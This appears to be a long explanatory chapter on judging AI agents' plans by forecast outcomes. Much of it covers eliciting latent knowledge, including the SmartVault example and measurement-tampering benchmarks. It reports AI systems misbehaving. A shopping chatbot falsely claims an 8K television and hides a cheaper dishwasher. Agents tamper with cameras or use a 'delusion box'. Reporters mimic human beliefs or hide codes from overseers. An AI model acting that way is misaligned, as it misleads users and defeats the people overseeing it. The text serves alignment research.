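Under either rule, scoring a single simulated future isn't enough. If the chance of harm is 3%, a predictor has to simulate about 100 futures to have a 95% chance of showing the harm at least once. An unlucky simulation can also make a sound decision look bad to the judge. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for judging a decision by its result, and *Lessons from Luck* (2026) found something like it in agents that keep notes for later runs. When the more reliable of two tools failed by chance and a model wrote a lesson about the failure, models that read the lesson chose the less reliable tool in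 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note.

### Feedback after the consequences

The most direct evidence for scoring outcomes comes from training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators rate or compare a model's replies, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this feedback contains an implicit forecast. Someone who rates shopping advice straight after the conversation hasn't received the product yet, so the rating reflects how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot helped to shape that expectation. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for making people optimistic, whether or not the product is any good.

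The argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = Σₛ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σₛ w(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world after the conversation, and U(s) is how well things are expected to go for the user from there. The evaluator's beliefs supply the probabilities b(s), and a world model supplies w(s). The chatbot's claims can change b(s) but not w(s), as long as the builder keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The conversation still affects what the user decides to do, and the feedback should measure that effect.

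In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a world model simulates the user's decision and its result, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing both the conversation and the simulated result. Liang and colleagues, who developed the method, also show that stopping the simulation after N steps changes the difference in total reward between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ), where each step counts γ times as much as the one before and R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward at any step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, fifty steps leave an error below 0.05, on a scale where the largest possible total is 10. The bound assumes that the simulated steps are accurate.

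The tests used chatbots that recommend products, restaurants or online courses. Every conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features but the user couldn't, and the user had an absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

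The chatbots were small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the user, the evaluator and the world model. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
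| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback left users very satisfied, but they mostly bought the wrong product. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended a $1,010 television and said it had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's table didn't specify the resolution. After training with simulated outcomes, it recommended the $1,438 television, the cheapest that met the requirement.

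The last row of the table matters for anyone who doesn't have a separate, stronger predictor. The chatbot's own model simulated outcomes less accurately, but most of the gain remained. Liang and colleagues explain that a simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot doesn't benefit from distorting its advice. That explanation would fail if the simulator's prompt included the policy's text, as it does in some guardrails that read an agent's plan.

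A study with 200 people compared versions of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback with versions trained on simulated outcomes. Ratings straight after the conversation were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for simulated outcomes. Once participants learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for immediate feedback and 3.71 for simulated outcomes. The regret rate, which depended on whether buyers kept or returned the item, was 64% for immediate feedback and 23% for simulated outcomes.

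This is good evidence that early impressions can reward the wrong behaviour, but the forecasting was easy. Whether a television has 8K resolution can be looked up in a table, and that fact determines most of the score. Liang and colleagues also report a failure that would matter more in other settings. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. In this version of the method, the simulated outcome covered only the purchased item, so it showed the evaluator that the customer's requirement had been met but not that the cheaper model would also have met it. Showing the evaluator every option would expose this, but outside a simulated shop it would mean forecasting the outcome of every action the user didn't take.

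MONA, a method that trains an agent on an overseer's advance approval, depends on the kind of foresight that RLHS tries to remove.

### Adding up harms and benefits

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built an early judge that weighs many consequences at once. It decides whether a chatbot should answer a request. One language model lists the people and groups the answer could affect, the kinds of harmful action it could lead to and the effects on each group. A second model does the same for benefits. The effects carry labels for likelihood, severity and immediacy. A separate formula with 28 weights then adds them up:

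harmfulness = Σ W(action type) × W(likelihood) × W(severity) × W(immediacy)

Harms add to a request's score and benefits subtract from it, and the system classifies the request as unsafe if the total is above zero. For the question "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the three largest harms contributed 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07, and the three largest benefits contributed −0.13 each. The total was −0.05, so the system classified the question as safe. A bank that wanted a stricter rule could raise the weight on deception without retraining either language model.

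SafetyAnalyst averaged an F1 score of 81.2 across six benchmarks. F1 is measured out of 100 and falls with both missed harms and false alarms. WildGuard, a direct evaluator, scored 71.7, and GPT-4 scored 81.6 when asked only whether a request was harmful. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per request, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard. SafetyAnalyst didn't beat GPT-4, and its main advantage is that its tree lets a reviewer see why a request failed.

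Inspecting the weights, which Li, Pyatkin and colleagues fitted to 500 labelled requests, reveals several problems. Effects with a low likelihood received weights near zero, and "low" covers everything below 30%, so a 25% chance of death counts for almost nothing. Severity levels above "minor" all received the same weight. The formula has no weight for the type of effect, so a death can count the same as a damaged reputation. Randomly shuffling the severity labels lowered the F1 score on one set of ordinary requests only from 90.9 to 90.7, whereas shuffling the likelihoods lowered it to 82.0. The benchmarks apparently reward spotting probable harms and seldom require weighing a rare disaster against a common nuisance, which an agent's guardrail has to do regularly.

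The total also depends on how many effects the predictor lists. For harmful requests, GPT-4o listed 13.6 affected parties on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 22. Splitting the same harm among more groups raises the total, so a builder who changes the predictor probably has to refit the judge. The predictor can also miss the main harm. When asked about a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under one, SafetyAnalyst listed no physical harm to the babies.

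In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) follow consequences further into the future. A language model lists events that could follow from a chatbot's advice, then events that could follow from those, and labels each with a likelihood, severity and time scale. The system selects the most likely and most severe events, identifies the groups they would affect, and generates feedback from each group's point of view. The chatbot uses that feedback to revise its advice.

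With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the revised answers beat those from a debate among several copies of the model in 99% of comparisons on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. On WildGuardMix, they won 50% of comparisons and lost 39%. Neither benchmark concentrates on delayed harm, so Sun and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts in which harm would come indirectly, and they report an improvement of over 20% on these. The model that predicts events also labels severity and writes the groups' concerns, which are judgments, even though Sun and colleagues stress that it doesn't need good values because it only works out what would follow.

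Any judge has to choose how far ahead to look and whose interests to count. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make both choices part of their case for an optional chatbot mode that aims at people's long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. One practical approach is to ask about each time horizon separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), people ranked advice both by what the person asking would want now and by what would help in the longer term. The second ranking was still a prediction, because nobody followed up to see which advice helped.

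### Wrongful acts with good results

So far, the judge has treated an action as good if its results are good, in line with consequentialist theories of ethics. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), deontological theories hold that duties, rules and rights constrain what people may do regardless of the consequences.

Suppose an agent negotiating for a buyer falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. The supplier cuts its price by $800, still makes a profit and never finds out about the lie. The forecast "the buyer saves $800 and both sides are satisfied" would score well, but many people would say the agent shouldn't have lied. The same problem arises when an agent breaks a promise nobody remembers, or reads a patient's records without consent and uses them to help the patient.

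SafetyAnalyst handles such cases poorly, although its action types include deception and manipulation. Its formula multiplies the weight for deception by the weights of its effects, so a lie with no listed effects adds zero. Losing access to accurate information is one of the possible effects, so the system could count the lie as a harm to the supplier, but only if the language model lists that effect. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that summing effects won't be enough for safe decisions, and suggest that future work consider weighting the actions themselves.

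The usual reply is to include the agent's actions in the description of the outcome. The forecast becomes "the buyer saves $800 after the agent tells the supplier about an offer that didn't exist", and the judge can give it a lower score for the lie. The expected-score formula stays the same because an outcome can include how it came about.

The split's usefulness depends on how much of the agent's action the forecast describes. If the forecast reproduces the whole plan, the judge again has to read scripts it can't follow. If the predictor includes only the morally relevant parts, it has to decide what is morally relevant, which was meant to be the judge's job. A fixed list of factual questions is a reasonable compromise. The predictor could always report whether the agent would state anything false, use anything without permission or break a commitment, and the judge would then decide how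 much each of these matters.

Whether an action is wrong can also depend on parts of the latent state that no log records. A false statement is a lie only if the agent had reason to know it was false, and a patient may have consented in a conversation that was not in the predictor's input.

Writing the lie into the outcome also means that a large enough benefit can justify it. If the judge scores the lie at −5, a saving worth 3 doesn't justify it but a saving worth 8 does. Someone who thinks an agent should never lie for profit will object to any such score. A limit on the probability of lying suits this view better, because an agent whose plan includes a lie is almost certain to tell it, and that exceeds any reasonable limit. But limits are hard to apply when every option breaks a rule. In one scenario in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Emma's employer knowingly makes a product that could harm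 consumers. Reporting it would protect them, but she and many colleagues would lose their jobs. A judge with absolute rules on both loyalty and public safety would reject all her options, and someone would still have to weigh them.

A language model acting as judge may also apply its own rules to the acts it reads about. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models advising on healthcare decisions adhered to procedural fairness, and did so more firmly when they reasoned longer. A builder who wants a judge to score only outcomes should check that it does so.

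### Who words the forecast

The writer of a forecast influences what the judge notices. "The update succeeds for 4,900 customers" and "100 customers lose their records" could describe the same event. Psychologists call it a framing effect when presentation changes a judgment but the facts stay the same. *Framing Matters* (2026) links these effects to which aspects of a situation the wording makes stand out.

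Some language models' choices depend heavily on whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The models could also open cards containing more information. In the balanced comparison, this brought the gap in choices between the two wordings within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. If a model this sensitive to wording is scoring outcomes, giving it a longer forecast would probably not fix the problem.

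Other evidence is more reassuring. A 2026 study by Ge and colleagues found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional stories changed models' decisions by −0.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while people in comparable experiments usually show clear effects. Susceptibility seems to vary with the model and the type of framing, so builders have to test the particular model they use as a judge.

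The easiest test is to write each outcome both ways and score both versions. If the scores differ by more than a set margin, a person can review the case. Having the predictor report counts instead of vague descriptions also helps, since "100 customers" is harder to soften than "some disruption".

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reviews findings that safety judges can reverse a verdict when only the format of the content changes, and that an earlier score for the same item pulls a judge's new score towards it. A fixed template that omits the predictor's own risk rating removes both influences. The paper also cites evidence that language models rate a document lower after seeing highly relevant ones, which is a reason to have the judge score each candidate plan in a separate response.

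A builder who keeps old forecasts can check them for a consistent slant. *Evaluating Goal-Conditioned Distortion in Factually Grounded LLM Communication* (2026) matched each sentence a model wrote to a true source fact. A second model scored the sentence 1 if the wording favoured an institution's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. Softening a negative fact or adding reassurance counted as favouring the goal. Once the outcomes are known, the builder could use the same method to see whether the predictor tends to make the agent's plans look better than they were.

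When a record of the real event exists, a blinded judge can also compare it with the forecast. *Augur* (2026) simulates public reactions to proposed decisions. In its test, a judge rated simulated and real reactions one at a time, without knowing which were which or how things turned out. The paper concluded that the simulations were faithful in substance, though the test covered only 16 cases.

These checks mostly catch slanted wording. The forecasts left out the cheaper dishwasher and the harm to the babies, and rewording a forecast can't restore facts it omits. The fixed questions about false statements, permission and commitments would help, as would a requirement to always name everyone affected. A second predictor with different training would also help, provided it works from the original situation and never reads the first forecast.

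## When the forecast looks good and the result is bad

The forecast that missed the babies was incomplete, and a better predictor would have mentioned them. Sensor tampering is harder to deal with because an accurate forecast of the observations misleads the judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the fullest account of this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a predictor to reveal facts that its forecasts depend on but don't show.

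### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors, locks and other devices, which can work together in ways too complicated for its owners to manage, so they build an AI system to run it. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. People score how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict those scores. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one with the highest predicted score.

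Because this evaluator is factored, people who can't follow the actions can still tell whether a video shows a diamond on its pedestal. But some action sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and their videos would look just as good.

In this made-up example, the judge gives 1 to a safe diamond and 0 to a lost one.

| Plan | Camera shows the diamond | Diamond is there | Score from the observation | Score from the latent state |
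|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guard the diamond | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: tamper with the camera | 99% | 10% | 0.99 | 0.10 |

An evaluator that scores observations picks plan B because a recording keeps the diamond on camera more reliably than a guard does. In at least 89 of every 100 futures under that plan, the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. This can happen even if no part of the system is trying to fool anyone.

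A stricter judge makes the mistake worse. Suppose it gives an empty pedestal −20 instead of 0. From the video, plan A now scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1 and plan B scores 0.79. Plan B's lead grows from 0.09 to 1.89, even though its true expected score is −17.9.

The predictor's 99% for plan B depends on the plan interfering with the camera. If the predictor had treated the camera as working normally, it would have forecast an empty pedestal in most futures. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe the predictor as "knowing" about the tampering. As informal tests of whether a predictor knows a fact, they suggest that some feature of its computation should reliably track the fact and that this feature should improve its forecasts. They don't offer a formal definition, and argue that they don't need one yet because the failures they describe are clear-cut.

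### Scoring the world instead of the sensors

The idea that an agent might settle for good readings predates the SmartVault. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that can alter its observations before they reach it. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action, so it can leave its observations unchanged or replace them with any others.

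An agent that maximises a reward signal would use the box. Suppose it earns an average reward of r per step without the box and believes with probability p that the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step, because a working box can deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone gives at most p × r + (1 − p), even assuming a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once p is above 1 / (2 − r). An agent that earns 0.9 without the box would start cheating by the time it is 91% sure that the box exists, and it can explore until it is that sure.

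An agent with a goal would also use the box if the goal is defined by observations, because the box can display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would make the box display something easy to predict. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking one would not use the box constantly, since it learns little from a display it programmed itself. Their arguments are informal and concern idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

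Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a solution and illustrated it with his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged it from his mental model of the house, not from what he could see at that moment. Someone who cares about dogs in this way has a reason to avoid delusions, which would make the model less accurate.

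Hibbard's agent works the same way. It first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, h, and then calculates utility from the states in that model. In simplified form,

utility(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × U(s)

where s is a possible latent state. This resembles the factored evaluator's formula, except that U applies to the latent state and not to what the sensors show. In the vault, it gives the last column of the table, and plan A wins.

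Hibbard worked through two small invented worlds. In one, a true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one, and the agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. An agent that watches the variable predicts three steps out of four correctly and has to guess the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps the delusion box switched on, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continued observation, which removes the incentive to leave the box off.

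The bigger weakness is the function U. A designer has to write it before the agent has learned its model, for example as "1 when John Smith is healthy". Some procedure must find John Smith and his health in whatever model the agent learns. Hibbard assumes such a procedure exists, but concedes that a description might match nothing in the model. The model may also be wrong. In a shorter account, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

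John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why showing people more detailed observations isn't enough to avoid this matching problem. An AI system trying to learn what someone wants could show them pictures from two possible worlds and ask which is better. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country that the pictures don't show. The person would rank the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. They care about a variable in their own understanding of the world, and the pictures are only evidence about it. *the pointers problem distilled* adds that people value some things they could never observe, such as another person's experience of happiness.

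### Two reporters that give the same answers

If the predictor's computation tracks the facts people care about, a builder can try to extract them. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter that answers questions in ordinary language. It shares the part of the predictor's computation that works out what is happening. Before approving a plan, the judge could ask whether the diamond would still be on its pedestal. A "no" would be enough to reject plan B, even if the judge didn't know how the tampering worked.

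People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They could let a weak AI system run the vault so they can follow everything it does. This system might sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The reporter learns to answer questions about these cases, and the builder hopes it will also answer truthfully about plans nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe one way this can fail. They imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets (diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which) but use different variables. People might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

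A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use, so that it answers with what people should believe. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the people's categories covers that location. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it? |
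|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the robber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber leaves with the diamond on camera | No | No | Yes |
| The robber clumsily covers the camera and takes it | No | No | Yes |
| The robber tampers undetectably and takes it | No | Yes | No |

Training corrects a reporter's wrong answers, but both reporters answer correctly on the cases that people can label, so the labels don't determine which one training will produce. If it produces a human simulator, the reporter will say that the diamond is safe in about 99% of plan B's futures, and the evaluator will choose plan B again.

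Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If tampering fools the labellers in 10 cases out of 50,000, a human simulator reproduces all 10 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while a direct translator loses 10 points for answering those cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues think builders have good options here. They could penalise only answers that a person is confident are worse than some alternative, and use an AI critic to warn labellers how they might be wrong. Their main concern is that the two reporters would score equally well even if every label were correct.

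They look for solutions by playing a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, but the reporter's answer has to be plainly false about something the predictor's computation tracks. A counterexample therefore shows that a method can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

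### More sensors and better labels

The most obvious remedy, installing more sensors, helps but can still fail. Suppose the vault has a second camera that plan B doesn't touch, and the judge gives 1 only when both cameras show the diamond. Plan B then scores at most 0.10, but a plan that fools both cameras 95% of the time would beat plan A again. Christiano and colleagues support having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system may find a plan that defeats them all. Human inspectors don't solve the problem either, because in the worst case the system would incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

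Another remedy is to have someone with inside information do the labelling. A trusted operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of a few and exploits one that an observer misses, so the observer concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates this observer would now get training questions wrong. However, a reporter could instead imitate an observer who checks all 100. It would do well in training and still miss tampering that relies on something no human knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory in conditions that look harmless.

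The builder could then try to teach the labellers more. AI assistants might run experiments, propose explanations and pass on what they learn. To keep the assistants trustworthy, the builder could use methods such as debate, which break difficult tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, but object that they may need too much computation. Training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. If so, a predictor could contain facts that the assistants don't have enough computation to discover and explain, and a reporter that imitates well-informed labellers would miss tampering that uses those facts.

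That objection depends on their own rule that a solution may use only slightly more computation than training the system without it. They adopted the rule because they expect that someone would otherwise build the system without the solution. An organisation that has to protect a few critical machines might be willing to use a hundred times more computation, which would weaken the objection in its case.

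The last proposal of this kind, imitative generalisation, skips the explanations. A computer searches for the change to people's understanding of the world that would let them best predict the videos. The operator then adopts that understanding, uses it to run the vault, and labels the results. The method is speculative, but Christiano and colleagues again assume it works. In their counterexample, the best understanding for predicting videos may not include diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict every pixel without being able to tell whether there had been a theft.

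### Ontology identification

A reasoner's ontology is the set of things it takes the world to contain. Ontology identification is the task of matching the variables in a predictor's model to the things people talk about. It is the case of ELK where the predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model and the main difficulty is finding that match.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to three fixed rules. The predictor learns the cells and the rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are live in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the counts in terms of familiar objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. A direct translator needs the pattern of cells that corresponds to an object to report whether it is present, while a human simulator needs only a model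 of how people expect objects to behave. The pattern for a small object is short. If people's everyday objects were each made of millions of cells, however, the direct translator would have to store every pattern in full. The human simulator's rules would grow more slowly and could end up much simpler.

Researchers often illustrate ontology mismatches with examples from physics, such as people who think about solid objects and a predictor that represents only atoms. Christiano and colleagues find these examples useful but don't expect such mismatches in practice. They worry much more about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's internal variables don't correspond to any concept people would recognise. Researchers looking inside large language models find some structures they can identify and a lot they can't.

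Christiano and colleagues also think the right match might be obvious once someone found it. Suppose somebody gave us the program running our universe, along with the software that turns it into video. Working out the program's laws from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in it might take only a few, because the correct match would explain so much at once. But a builder needs to know more than that people would recognise the match in order to train a reporter, and they want to be able to say how people would recognise it for any model they might be given.

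The builder doesn't have to match everything, since the reporter only has to answer questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer. Suppose someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one. It is plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, even if philosophers can argue about when two chairs count as the same. A judge mostly needs to know whether things look normal for the normal reason. When a camera shows happy people, the judge needs to rule out a faulty light detector, a recording, robots that look like people, and actors trained to seem happy, but the reporter doesn't have to explain how any of these would work.

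Even a complete solution to ontology identification would leave part of ELK unsolved. A predictor might train smaller models or search for plans as part of its computation, and those inner processes could contain facts that the reporter doesn't extract. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification is 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

### Penalising the human simulator

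Since the labels can't separate the two reporters, a builder can try to separate them by how they work. Training would then minimise

errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters make no errors, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder has to find something that the human simulator always needs more of.

Penalizing complexity may favor the direct translator only when the predictor is small. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator only has to find a few concepts in the predictor. But the direct translator's size depends on the predictor, unlike the human simulator's. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a human simulator needs a billion parameters. The penalty would favor a direct translator that needs 10 million for a small predictor, but not one that needs 5 billion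 for a much larger predictor.

Penalising computation has a better chance, because the predictor has already worked out what happened and the direct translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to reason from the video each time. However, the questions people can label may not require much reasoning, and neither reporter could answer the hardest ones, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than the earlier ones, and think a well-chosen set of questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

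A related penalty applies to reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's computation. If a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that tears after he leaves, a direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen tears, because that affects what a viewer would conclude. The penalty fails if the robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the tampering is complete, a reporter can be sure that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible would therefore say that the diamond is safe.

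A direct translator is also specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, so it would produce nonsense if someone rearranged the variables. A human simulator would keep working because it uses only the actions and the video. This suggests penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. But a human simulator could include a check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. The check would add very little to the simulator if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of countless atoms obeying the same few laws would.

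Finally, a builder could compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If two situations are nearly identical and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where people would notice it, that is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues expect that a bad reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent, and that in some possible worlds this would take less effort than direct translation, though they call their argument "very far from watertight".

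None of these penalties guarantees a direct translator, but each makes the human simulator's task harder or means it incurs the smaller penalty in fewer situations. By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental obstacle rather than a long series of technical ones.

### What the prize entries added

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then held a two-month contest. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 proposals received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it overcame every counterexample the group had published, so the group had to look for a new counterexample to each winning idea.

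The largest group of winners wanted to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI model. That model might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and true answers about hidden facts should help it more than answers about appearances. But the reporter could pass on a code through its choice of words, so entrants limited the possible answers and required them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could still hide the code in its answers about details the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would prevent this, but wherever tampering is possible, the video leaves some relevant questions open, including whether tampering occurred.

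Another winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world changes gradually. A robber might raise a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports that the diamond is gone until the screen goes up too fast to see, then suddenly reports that it is safe. A direct translator reports that the diamond is gone every time. It is hard to measure how much the world has changed, though, because the predictor might store its information as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the meaning.

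The entry closest to common opinion among machine-learning researchers proposed training a series of increasingly capable predictors and adjusting the reporter a little each time. The first predictor could be simple enough that direct translation is the easiest way to answer, and keeping the reporter honest might then always take a smaller change than switching to simulating a human. The counterexample is a predictor that, partway through the series, starts to use an entirely new way of predicting alongside the old one. Translating the new method takes a large addition to the reporter, even if the predictor uses it only a little at first, and adding a human simulator for those cases might take less. The reporter could then tell the truth about some situations and imitate people in others.

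The table shows the objections to some of the other ideas.

| Proposal | The group's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's internal values | Working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer values than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compressor could simulate people and keep only what they would conclude |
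| Use the reporter to alter one fact in the predictor and check that its other answers change sensibly | The reporter could detect the alteration and imitate a person imagining that the fact was different |
| Penalise a reporter that is easy to convert into a model of human beliefs | A scrambled human simulator would be hard to convert |
| Train several reporters and require them to agree | Agreement only helps if some are direct translators, and it may favour the simulators |

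The Alignment Research Center had to make further pessimistic assumptions to find counterexamples to several winning entries. The objection to compression, for instance, depends on the assumption that an ideal code can be approximated with little computation, and the group said it wasn't clear that this was feasible.

### Is the worst case the likely one?

That is one reason to doubt that ordinary training would fail as badly as the counterexamples suggest. A counterexample that needs several unlucky conditions at once is enough to win the game, but it may describe few real systems. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained only on easy questions could plausibly answer hard ones honestly. The predictor already has to represent the situation to forecast it, and putting that representation into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

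Most of the counterexamples also depend on direct translation being harder to learn than simulating people. A predictor built from a language model has learned from human writing, so it may represent diamonds, files and passwords in nearly human terms, and a short translation might be enough. But the same training also teaches it a great deal about what people believe when they read a text or see a screen. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people instead of building its own, which would make simulation easier to learn too. Starting from a language model therefore makes both kinds of reporter easier to learn, and theory alone doesn't show which would be learned first.

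They describe two views that they think optimists implicitly hold. One is that ELK will turn out to be easy in practice, either because honest answers generalise or because researchers learn to read facts directly from a model's internal computation. The other is that ELK only becomes a problem for systems far more capable than people, and that weaker systems, trained on tasks people can check, will help solve it before then.

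A builder can also get some protection without being sure that any one reporter is honest. Christiano and colleagues propose training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. If each of five reporters had an independent 40% chance of being a direct translator, the chance of having at least one would be about 92%. But the five would share a predictor and many labels, so the true figure would be lower. The method also depends on nobody training the reporters to sound alarmed, because then a warning would mean little.

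The argument for preparing for the worst case anyway is that failure might come with little warning. A method that relies on people seeing through an AI system's plans could work for years, then fail soon after the system becomes more capable than they are. The messiness of real models may only delay this failure. As an illustration, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that fails at a billion parameters in a tidy imaginary predictor might last until a trillion in a real one.

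In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of progress within a year that would change the outlook at 25%. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Measuring that requires experiments on trained models, using cases where the experimenters know what happened and the people labelling the data don't.

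The builder of a guardrail can set up a small version of this. In a test copy of the agent's environment, one person stages tampering and keeps a private record of it, while others label the reporter's training data from the screens and logs alone. If the reporter catches staged cases that they missed, it isn't just copying the labellers. It could still be copying a more thorough observer, so the test is weaker evidence that it would catch tampering the person staging it couldn't have thought of.

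## Experiments on getting models to report what they know

Researchers began creating cases like this in experiments in 2023. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) introduced four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate that an outcome happened when it didn't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) released language models that answer falsely whenever a certain name appears in the question. Both studies used models that are small and old by now, but the studies' designs still isolate the problem well.

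### When every measurement looks right

The dataset closest to the SmartVault consists of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, a list containing a diamond object, and then runs code for a protector and a robber. Three print statements measure how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the vault's text description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector replaces the functions that report the shine and the description, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. All three measurements look right even though the diamond is gone.

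Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 simple types of action for the trusted diamond programs, none of which leads to tampering. The untrusted programs also use 76 harder types, and in 10% of the untrusted training programs the measurements look right although the diamond is gone. Anyone building a detector sees the measurements in both parts but doesn't know whether those in the untrusted part match the truth.

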